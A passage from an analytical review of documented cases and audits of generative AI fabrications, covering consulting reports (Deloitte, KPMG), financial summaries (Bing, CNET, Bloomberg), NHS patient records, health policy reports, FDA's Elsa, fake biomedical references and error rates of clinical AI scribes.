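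Deloitte replaced the invented paper attributed to Adams, on lessons from the social security system, with an article she had written about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, and added a second work by other authors. It is hard to see the invented reference as a badly formatted version of her real article. If a firm can swap a source for one on a different subject and leave the finding unchanged, the finding probably never depended on the source. The finding may still be right, but readers take a footnote as a reason to believe the sentence it is attached to, and some of these footnotes gave no such reason.

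To test the defence properly, someone outside the firm would have to list the evidence for each finding, remove whatever is false and check which findings the remaining evidence supports. Deloitte reviewed its own work and, as expected, reached a conclusion in its favour. The department kept working on the recommendations but warned that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility" of the analysis.

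The same defence is weaker for the marketing reports. KPMG's false case studies were the main content of the part of the report where they appeared. PwC referred to supporting citations, but the number of charging points and the list of governments using its product were claims in the text, and a better citation would not correct a number more than three times too high. EY did not claim that its findings still held.

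### Financial results, advice and news

Three earlier cases are closer to the summaries that investors and savers read. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft demonstrated a new chatbot in its Bing search engine by asking it to summarize the quarterly results of the clothing company Gap. The chatbot gave an operating margin of 5.9%, which appears nowhere in Gap's announcement. Gap had reported 4.6%, or 3.9% after adjustments. The chatbot also misread an item, presenting Gap's unadjusted gross margin of 37.4% as the adjusted one.

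Any checks Microsoft made before the event missed the invented margin. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found it by comparing the answer with Gap's announcement, and published the errors six days after the event in a blog post, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview period. The error was found after Microsoft had shown the answer publicly, though there is no sign that an investor traded on it. This is the clearest financial fabrication of the seven cases and one of the easiest to check, since the source was public and a few pages long.

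The technology site CNET published 77 short AI-drafted articles, most of them explaining personal finance. CNET told readers that its editors had reviewed and fact-checked them. One article gave the first-year interest on $10,000 in a savings account at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. The news site Futurism pointed out errors in January 2023, about two months after the first articles appeared. CNET then audited all 77 and corrected 41. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that a small number needed substantial correction and that others had minor faults, such as transposed numbers or vague wording. The errors were mostly faulty explanations rather than fabrications, and nobody knows whether any savers acted on them.

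In January 2025 Bloomberg began putting AI-written summaries at the top of its news articles. The New York Times reported in March that Bloomberg had corrected at least 36 of them. One misstated the timing of new American tariffs, although the article beneath it was right. Another gave wrong figures for investment funds because it mixed up two types. Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its standards and that its journalists could remove any that did not. Bloomberg made the corrections after publication, and its customers include traders who act on headlines within seconds, so even a quick correction could have come too late for some. The public reports do not identify a trade that relied on a wrong summary.

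None of the seven cases comes from a broker's research note, a company's regulatory filing or an adviser's letter to a client. FINRA's list of uses shows that firms are summarising documents with these tools, so the lack of cases doesn't mean that these notes, filings and letters are free of fabrications.

### What case reports cannot show

A fabrication becomes a public case only if it gets past the firm's own reviewers and an outsider then finds it and publicises it. If f is the share of escaped fabrications that go on to become public, the number of cases is

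N × p × (1 − d) × f

Suppose two firms each draft 1,000 reports, 100 of which contain a fabrication. The first firm catches 90 of them, and outsiders expose half of the 10 that escape. The second catches only 50, and outsiders expose a tenth of the 50 that escape. Both firms end up with five public cases. The number of public cases doesn't show that the first firm reviews far better, because firms don't publish the share of fabrications they catch and nobody outside knows what share of the rest is exposed.

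The Deloitte letter is a rare admission that reviewers caught some AI errors before sign-off, but it does not say how many. Firms have little reason to publish such numbers, and a client that finds an invented source in a private report has little reason to publicise it. The client may settle for a correction or a refund. After the welfare review, Australia's Department of Finance asked Deloitte how it had made sure similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a story from The Australian Financial Review. The department also wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year. It had no other way to find out about further errors, since a reader who happened to know Crawford's work had found the ones it knew about.

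How quickly fabrications were discovered depended on who was looking. Rudge's discovery reached the press eight days after publication. The false statements in the KPMG report went undiscovered for eight months, although some were about four large organisations that could have recognised them at any time. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador released a Deloitte health plan in May 2025, and its false citations went undiscovered until a local news outlet exposed them in November (Fortune, 2025). These delays cover only fabrications that someone eventually found, so the true average is longer.

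The cases are also biased towards false citations, because an outsider or a program can look up a reference but not a figure from client interviews. GPTZero's search starts from reference lists, so it would miss a false interview figure unless the same report also contained a bad citation. Fake references may therefore dominate the consulting cases more because of how people search than because of what the models invent.

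CNET's audit avoids part of this problem because it covered every article, including those that no one had complained about. Outsiders had reported only a few errors, but the audit led to corrections in more than half of the articles. That figure includes trivial faults as well as serious ones and comes from software that is now several generations old, so it is a poor guide to current fabrication rates. It does show that outsiders may report far fewer errors than a full check finds.

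## Case reports from medicine and health policy

Patient records are private, so an invented entry usually becomes public only if the patient finds it and tells someone. In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London received a letter inviting him to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, examined his records and traced the diagnosis to a summary by Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests summaries and codes for documents arriving at a doctor's practice.

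### The London diabetes case

The man had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary omitted this and instead described chest pain, shortness of breath and likely angina from coronary artery disease. It also listed a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and drugs with doses. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". That address looks like filler from a sample document, and anyone who read it closely would have had reason to doubt the rest.

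Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser, who prepares such documents for the patient's record, had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error and said that a person has to review every document before the practice files it. British rules for tools in Annie's class require that reviewer to be a clinician, and it is unclear whether the summariser was one.

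According to Noble, the reviewer found the fabrication before sign-off, but it still entered the record. The formula for escaped errors is valid only if reviewers delete every error they find, which did not happen here. An experiment in which people only mark errors would have counted this reviewer as successful.

The second discovery came after the invitation had been sent, presumably because of the false entry. The patient had first taken the letter for an administrative mistake. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his notes together. Without that appointment, he might have thrown the letter away and the diagnosis might have stayed in his record. The known effect on his care was one unnecessary invitation, and there is no report that anyone prescribed him the drugs. But a doctor treating him in an emergency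 could have found a false diagnosis of heart disease and a full list of false medicines in his record.

### Errors that patients reported to Healthwatch England

Healthwatch England is the official body that represents patients in the English health service. Its 2026 report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from people who chose to answer a short survey. Several patients noticed errors that their health professional had missed. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and reported it. Staff eventually corrected the error and called it a typo.

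The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives more detail, drawing on a Guardian story about the watchdog's warning. A test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective layer around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of a condition that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Another summary recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking the antidepressant Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

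The advice about Prozac was a hallucinated fact that misled someone, although The Next Web concludes that this happened in none of these cases. The swapped drug is a misread item, and the missing migraine instruction is an omission. The demyelination error is harder to classify because the scribe started from a real result but produced a diagnosis that the test had ruled out. Asgari and colleagues count such reversals as hallucinations.

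The patients found these errors after sign-off. One had already received the false diagnosis of a nerve condition, but neither account establishes whether the errors changed anyone's treatment.

We cannot tell from the stories how common such errors are, because people chose whether to send them in. One person wrote to praise a clinic letter that was more accurate than usual. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes. Patients may also fail to connect an error with a scribe. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though in many cases there may not have been one.

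Patients are well placed to catch an invented symptom because they were at the consultation and know their own history, but they are unlikely to catch an error in an unfamiliar drug name. They may also be unable to prove a note wrong once the recording is gone. One person with a communication disability read AI-generated notes in the NHS app that did not match what they remembered or had meant to say.

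In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient says that on several occasions information they entered never reached their GP, and blames AI summarising. If the patient is right about the cause, the GP could not have noticed the omission even by reading the whole summary.

### Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

Invented studies in health policy are easier to trace than invented diagnoses, because governments publish the documents that cite them. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a Health Human Resources Plan, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025) describes the plan's ten-year staffing forecast for 21 health occupations and its more than 100 recommendations.

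*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an article in the Newfoundland and Labrador news outlet The Independent, identified at least four papers cited in the report that do not exist or appear not to. Invented sources had recently turned up in the province's education plan, which probably gave journalists a reason to check other reports.

Deloitte cited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and her colleagues for the claim that financial incentives cost less in the long run than recruiting and training new staff. When The Independent asked MacLeod, she said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one. The Independent also asked Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author of a paper on the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment. She said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of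 her six listed co-authors.

Another citation, on the workload of respiratory therapists, linked to a real article in the right journal but on a different subject, so checking that the links worked would have missed it. The society that owns the journal later confirmed that it had never published the cited paper.

Deloitte confirmed that it used AI in this case. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, a spokesperson said the firm had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations but had not used it to write the report. Deloitte stood by its recommendations, as it had in Australia. The province's health department later made a narrower defence, saying that the plan's long-term value lay in Deloitte's forecasting model, which the false citations did not affect. The defence appeared in an August 2026 article that FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information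 association, republished.

The department is probably right about the model, but two of the invented papers supported claims about cost, which health departments use to choose between paying current nurses more and recruiting new ones. No independent body has tested whether the recommendations hold without those papers. The province's accounting regulator could not investigate because the Deloitte company that produced the plan was outside its jurisdiction (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*).

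Journalists exposed the citations to invented papers almost six months after the plan's release. Nobody has linked a particular pay or recruitment decision to those papers, though officials had plenty of time to make one. The documented change came ten days after the first story, when the province's procurement agency added provisions on AI risk to its contract templates, according to Canadian Accountant.

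### The MAHA report

On 22 May 2025 the US government published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promoted it as "gold-standard" science with more than 500 citations. A week later NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* identified seven sources that appeared not to exist. NOTUS reporters had contacted the named authors and searched the journals' tables of contents. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, denied writing a paper on the overprescription of oral corticosteroids for asthma. A Google search for its exact title found only the MAHA report.

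Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, writes that four of the seven problems were nonexistent papers and the other three were real papers whose findings the MAHA report misrepresented. NOTUS describes four invented papers individually, so four is the safer number.

AI use is only suspected in this case. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the health department did not answer PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published Tuquero's article. The Washington Post found the text "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have reported seeing in its output, in some of the web addresses. This is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT while preparing the references, but it does not prove that ChatGPT invented these four.

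A spokesperson said that the substance of the report was unchanged, but two of the three passages discussed here were weakened after their sources were removed. The original cited an invented paper for its estimates that 20 to 25% of adolescents had anxiety symptoms and 15 to 20% had depressive symptoms. The replacement source, from the health research organisation KFF, gives 21% and 17%, which fall within those ranges. The original also said that 25 to 40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed, while the corrected version says only that there is evidence of overprescription. A passage on drug advertising had cited two more invented papers. The government replaced it with a more cautious sentence about what advertising "is believed to" do, based on data from 1994 to 2001.

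The journalists found the errors after publication but more than two months before the commission's policy strategy was due in August. No one has shown that a policy had relied on the invented papers by then.

### Elsa at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold, introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one of them: "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

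AI was certainly involved, but the evidence for the inventions is weaker than in the policy reports. It consists of anonymous testimony from employees, whose public accounts do not identify a specific invented study that others could look up. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other language models. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that staff did not have to use AI tools, according to NBC Palm Springs (2025).

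The employees evidently caught the fabrications they described, and there is no known case of a drug decision that relied on one. They mainly complain that checking takes time they do not always have.

### Fabricated references in medical journals

The policy reports came to light because a journalist happened to look. Two audits published in 2026 examined millions of papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published one as a research letter in The Lancet in May. They took about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifier. When an identifier led to a different paper, they searched for the cited title in four large databases and counted the reference as fabricated if none had it.

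CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. Two years later the share was one in 458, and in early 2026, up to the seventh week, it was one in 277. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in a paper on techniques for urinary diversion surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, each fitted to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. The automated system had a precision of 91%, so about one flag in eleven was wrong.

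Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a looser test. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not find anywhere, then subtracted the share from before language models were in wide use. In their sample from PubMed Central, the excess had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. Topaz's rate at the end of that year works out to roughly 0.013%, about a twentieth as much. Topaz's method misses invented references that have no identifier, which probably explains much of the gap. Zhao's method estimates a total but can't identify individual invented references, and any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match would inflate the estimate.

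Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither audit proves that AI invented a given reference. Topaz and colleagues also found patterns that suggest paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Signs of AI writing in the surrounding text would not prove that AI invented the reference either. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed such signs, so most papers with entirely genuine references would show them too. The timing and scale of the rise make AI the most likely main cause, but its role in any single paper is only suspected.

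Zhao and colleagues also measured how many invented references survive publication. They compared 2,241 papers with untraceable references on bioRxiv, where biologists post work before peer review, with the versions that journals later published. About 85% of the invented references remained, and authors, reviewers and editors had removed the rest. The estimate leaves out papers that journals rejected, and checking references is not a standard part of peer review, so it is weak evidence of how many invented references reviewers could catch if they tried.

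Correction after publication is rarer still. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### How an invented study can reach a guideline

Suppose an author asks a chatbot for a source to support a claim, and the chatbot invents one, which the author cites in a paper. A later author making the same claim might copy the reference without opening it, which spreads the invented title, or cite the first author's paper, which hides the invention because readers see only a real publication. A review article then includes the claim, and the panel writing a clinical guideline cites the review.

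Systematic reviews that pool results have some protection against invented studies, because reviewers need the full text of each study to extract its numbers, and an invented study has no text. Narrative reviews and the background sections of guidelines don't involve this step. It is therefore worrying that Topaz and colleagues found a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Topaz warns that clinicians and guideline writers have no way of knowing that the evidence doesn't exist. They could look up every reference in a paper, but they would miss an invented reference in one of the papers it cites. The audit counted papers and references, so it does not show how often an invented study has changed a recommendation.

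Repeated citation also makes an invented study look more genuine. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This rule is sensible because the databases do not list every real work, but an invented study would also pass if enough authors had copied the reference. A reader who can't find a study may also assume the reference has a typing error, which is often reasonable because about a quarter of references in medical articles contain some mistake.

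### Who does the catching

| Case | AI use | Who found the error | Known effect by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| London patient record | Confirmed | A summariser, then a nurse and the patient | A screening invitation |
| Scribe errors reported to Healthwatch England | Reported by patients | Patients | One false diagnosis given to a patient; effect on treatment unknown |
| Newfoundland and Labrador plan | Confirmed for some citations | Journalists and the supposed authors | None shown in almost six months |
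| MAHA report | Suspected | Journalists and the supposed authors | None shown in one week |
| Elsa | Confirmed | FDA staff | None known |
| References in medical journals | Suspected | Academics using software | Unknown |

Most of the people who caught a specific invention knew something that the document's reviewers did not. The London patient knew that he didn't have diabetes, and MacLeod knew what her team had published. The journalists asked people who would know. This works for a false diagnosis or a paper attributed to a living researcher, but no patient or author would recognise an invented average waiting time as false.

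No signing clinician appears in the table, but this is only weak evidence that clinicians catch few inventions. A doctor who deletes an invented allergy before signing has no reason to report it, and the patient never learns of it. The consulting cases have the same selection problem, but the privacy of medical records makes it worse here. We only know about the FDA catches because staff spoke to a reporter, and about the one in the London summariser case because the correction was lost. To count such catches, researchers have to start from the drafts, as Ontario's auditor general did when reviewing tests of scribes on simulated consultations (Ars Technica, *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 2026).

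## Audits of medical notes and summaries

In an audit, reviewers compare every AI draft in a set with its source and count the errors, so the result doesn't depend on a patient or journalist noticing a mistake. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that variation reflects differences in software quality, but a good part comes from what the reviewers counted as an error and whether they calculated the rate per sentence or per note.

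### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The audit by Fox and colleagues is the most fully documented. The three commercial AI scribes they tested wrote 565 notes on the 142 consultations, because one product wrote two versions of each note. British doctors had recorded 57 of the consultations with actors playing the patients, and another 45 were simulated American consultations. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40 themselves. In 30 of those, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

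The audit used language models to find the errors. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one known type of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies, then read the full note and transcript for each of these candidates, under instructions to reject the candidate if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. About one in ten of the 5,898 candidates passed this review, leaving 618 verified findings.

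In total, 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27 to 36%) had at least one of these findings. This share counts any verified error, so the share with a fabrication is lower. About 29% of the findings were additions, 34% were wrong details and 23% were omissions. The rest were misplaced text or errors that did not fit the scheme. The 618 findings include repeats, since two passes could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

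Some of the inventions were strange. One scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned. The same product named a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, because the patient's real name was inaudible. Others would look normal to a reader. When a patient said the pain had started yesterday, the note gave a date in August 2026, which the scribe had calculated from the day the researchers played the recording.

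A scribe connected to a hospital's records would often receive the patient's name, sex and visit date, but these three products had no access to records. Excluding the invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still contained a verified error. Fox and colleagues warn against reading either percentage as the rate in a connected system. The rate also depended heavily on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for ten scenarios that one author had written without knowing about the planted details.

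Two clinicians checked samples of possible errors without knowing which ones the models had verified. Of the verified errors, a physician coauthor upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician with no other role in the study upheld 12 of 12. But the clinicians also judged all 13 candidates that the models had rejected to be genuine errors. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. Because the clinicians turned down only one of the 46 items, the results don't show which explanation is right.

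Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and paid for the study. The company gains if hospitals conclude that scribe errors are common and hard to measure. The team published its prompts and all 618 findings with the supporting transcript passages, so outsiders can repeat the method on other notes. However, they cannot recalculate the rate for each product because the team withheld the notes and the product names.

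### How the review standard changes the count

The most useful part of the study for interpreting other audits is its test of the review standard, the rule for what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, this time with a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

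| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

An audit of the same notes could therefore report errors in about a quarter of them or in nearly all. The choice of model also mattered. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. There is no outside standard for deciding which count is right. A hospital that wants tidy records might prefer the lenient count, while one that is mainly worried about false allergy entries would learn more from the strict count.

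Much of the extra material in the lenient count had little to do with invention. The strict panel verified 4.3% of the suspected cases of text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. Across the whole audit, the panel verified 24.6% of suspected fabrications, a higher share than for most error types, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can usually check whether a drug appears in a transcript by searching for it, but must judge what belongs in a note to decide whether it should have mentioned the patient's smoking. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, although a doctor who read only the relevant section would not have seen it.

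This helps explain why omissions were only 23% of the findings here but the large majority in most audits by human reviewers. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight acted consultations to seven scribes and compared the notes with corrected transcripts. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors and hallucinations 7.8%. Four doctors rated the severity of each error on a five-point scale, where 4 meant a likely effect on diagnosis or treatment. The average rating was 4 or higher for 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions. A single hallucination was therefore more likely to be serious, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 60% of the serious errors, which deleting every hallucination would have left in place.

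Where auditors draw the line between inference and invention also affects the count. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a language model check AI-written notes from 100 consultation transcripts. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when the model counted every claim not explicitly stated in the transcript. It fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found, after the researchers told the model to accept paraphrases, standard phrases and any conclusion that a trained clinician would reasonably draw.

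The second judge also had access to medical reference material and could search every section of the extracted facts for support, so the new definition does not explain the whole drop. The judge and the humans can also have the same average while flagging different claims. Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and has a commercial interest in reporting 9% rather than 35%.

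They are right that a literal standard makes no sense for clinical notes. A doctor who hears about "pain after every meal" and writes "postprandial pain" has invented nothing. But their standard also accepts "likely peptic ulcer disease" in the note of a patient who describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, even if the doctor never mentioned an ulcer. Four of the seven AI scribes that Draper and colleagues tested added a diagnosis the clinician had not proposed, usually benign enlargement of the prostate. Such a diagnosis may be medically reasonable, but a colleague who reads the note later will assume the doctor made it. Only the doctor can say whether that is true, and an audit that treats the diagnosis as supported does not count it as an invention.

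Human reviewers also use the word "hallucination" sparingly. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care*, clinicians identified 11 cases of inaccurate, incorrect or invented content in AI summaries and called only one a hallucination. That summary said a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. A reader who checked only the drug and the increase, which were both real, would have missed the invented reason.

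### Why rates per sentence look so much lower

The lowest published hallucination rate, 1.47%, comes from Asgari and colleagues, who had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The doctors found hallucinations in about 191 sentences. These include reversed facts and invented causes as well as fabrications, so the rate for fabrications alone is lower. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a company that sells an ambient scribe.

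With about 29 sentences in a note and an independent 1.47% chance of a hallucination in each, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

Errors probably cluster, because a poor recording or a confusing consultation can cause several at once. The 191 faulty sentences would affect about 43% of the notes if no note had more than one, but only about 14% if they came three to a note. So "98.5% of sentences are free of hallucinations" and "a third of notes contain one" could describe the same set of notes. The 35% is close to the headline figure from Fox and colleagues by coincidence, as they also counted omissions and discarded errors that their model classified as unimportant.

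Doctors sign whole notes, so the rate per note is a better guide to how often they sign something false. The rate per sentence shows how much correct text a reader must get through to find each error. At 1.47%, there is one error in about 68 sentences, or more than two full notes. A scribe could also halve the rate per sentence without removing any inventions by doubling the length of every note with safe, obvious statements.

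Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied the same classification to 11 AI drafts from a general hospital in Kyoto. Nine of the drafts contained at least one error. Six of the 19 hallucinations were fabrications, and Nakano and Imura judged that five of those six could cause problems in the patient's care. With so few drafts, the true share with an error could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Nakano and Imura also rated the drafts themselves while evaluating the workflow, though any bias in its favour would have lowered the error count.

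The Kyoto drafts came from routine work, and the hospital required a therapist to verify and correct each one. The median time to produce a summary, including checking, fell from 23 minutes to 10. Nakano and Imura did not report how many of the 19 hallucinations the therapists removed.

### Hospital summaries before and during live use

Three American hospital systems have studied AI summaries with their own doctors and patient records. In the first study, NYU Langone Health tested a tool built into its records system on 100 past admissions before introducing it. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared the tool's drafts with summaries that physicians had written for the same patients. Both covered the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during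 the stay.

Ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had 10 minutes to read a patient's chart and 3 minutes to edit each summary. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI versions and 44.8% in the physicians' versions. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited pairs, again without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI versions for completeness. When judging which version had less invented or erroneous content, they saw no difference in 129 of 200 comparisons, favoured the physician's version in 52 and the AI's in 19.

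The senior doctors gave no harm scores, but in 43 of the 52 comparisons they rated the physician's version only slightly better. They attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The older models in the test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could not process a whole chart at once, so the tool had to summarise summaries, which often put events out of order.

In Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, lead author William Small discussed the result as a case of automation bias. That is plausible, since the residents changed less of the AI text and left more errors in it. But the senior doctors saw only the edited versions, so the AI drafts may have started with more errors. In that case, residents could have caught the same share of errors in both kinds of draft and still left more in the AI text. NYU Langone has since linked each fact in a draft to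 the note it came from, and plans a randomised trial. Epic, which sells the tool, employed some of the study's authors.

Stanford piloted an AI system in real care for ten weeks in 2025. The system, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted hospital-course summaries overnight for the 11 physicians on one general medicine unit. It refined each draft, checked it for hallucinations and linked every statement to a source note. Physicians could use, edit or ignore the result, and they used AI text, with edits, in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). Grolleau and colleagues published the results, which epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) summarises.

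The physicians also gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. The system could not have included many of the omitted details, because they concerned events after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the notes. The physicians also used an AHRQ scale to judge what harm each draft could have caused if nobody had edited it. They saw no potential for harm in 88, possible mild harm in 11 and likely moderate harm in one.

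This is encouraging, but the physicians reported only what they noticed while discharging patients. An invented detail that a physician accepted as true would have gone into the final summary without appearing in the feedback. They also rated 40% of the drafts they had used but only 7% of those they had not, so there is little feedback on the rejected drafts, some of which may have been worse. Even without these problems, two hallucinations in 100 drafts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and no severe harm in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%. The unit's patients were also less seriously ill than those in many hospitals.

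At Mount Sinai in New York, Bodanki and colleagues studied an Epic tool that summarises a patient's existing notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the team collected 706 summaries from seven hospitals and used software to split them into single facts and check each one. The software flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in the 671 summaries that the team had not used to develop or test it. That is about seven flagged facts per summary, far more than the Stanford physicians reported.

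The checker disagreed with physicians on about 3% of the facts in a validation set of only five summaries. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be closer to 9%, and if all were misses, it would be closer to 15%. Yesil Science, a health technology company, calls the flagged facts fabricated, which probably overstates the finding because an automated flag for an unsupported statement can also cover misread details and inferences. The rate does not measure harm, since a wrong day and an invented drug each count as one fact.

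The tool used 5.8% of the available notes on average. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, so it could skip most of them without missing most of the information. When the researchers generated a summary for the same patient twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs. A colleague who opens the summary later may therefore read different claims, and an auditor who checks one version may not be checking the one a doctor relied on.

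Clinicians can also act on this kind of summary without signing it, so there may be no formal point at which anyone has to check it. In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. That share seems high for a tool with about seven flagged facts in every summary, though Yesil Science takes it as a sign of distrust because it is less than half.

### Errors in notes that physicians write

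Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes, so none of these error rates shows that AI makes records worse. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco compared AI-written and doctor-written narratives for the same 100 hospital stays, without knowing which were which. The AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' averaged 1.82, counting inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations together.

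The reviewers also scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7. The AI's errors averaged 1.35 and the physicians' 1.34, so the AI made more errors, but they were no worse on average. When the reviewers scored each narrative as a whole, the averages were very low for both, at 0.84 for the AI and 0.36 for the physicians. One AI narrative reached a score of 4, which indicates potential for permanent harm, and no physician's narrative did.

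UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* describes a more recent study at Stony Brook University of 60 complex hospital stays of one to three weeks. Reviewers preferred the AI summary for 95% of the stays, rated the AI summaries as more accurate and found fewer omissions in them. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and the reviewers' ratings of possible harm did not differ significantly. The stays in the San Francisco study lasted only three to six days. Software may help most with longer stays, because a doctor has more to read and remember. Better models probably also contributed to the AI's stronger results, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much.

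There is less evidence on consultation notes, and Fox and colleagues did not include notes by clinicians in their audit. They cite a comparison by Palm and colleagues, all of whom have ties to the company whose AI scribe they evaluated. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same consultations. If those figures are right, replacing physicians' notes with unedited AI notes raises the share containing hallucinations by 11 percentage points. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucination, and they may have counted reasonable inferences, since they reported hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes.

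Reddy and colleagues, also cited by Fox and colleagues, compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters, who did not know each note's source, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. But people writing notes for a study may take more care than a busy doctor would.

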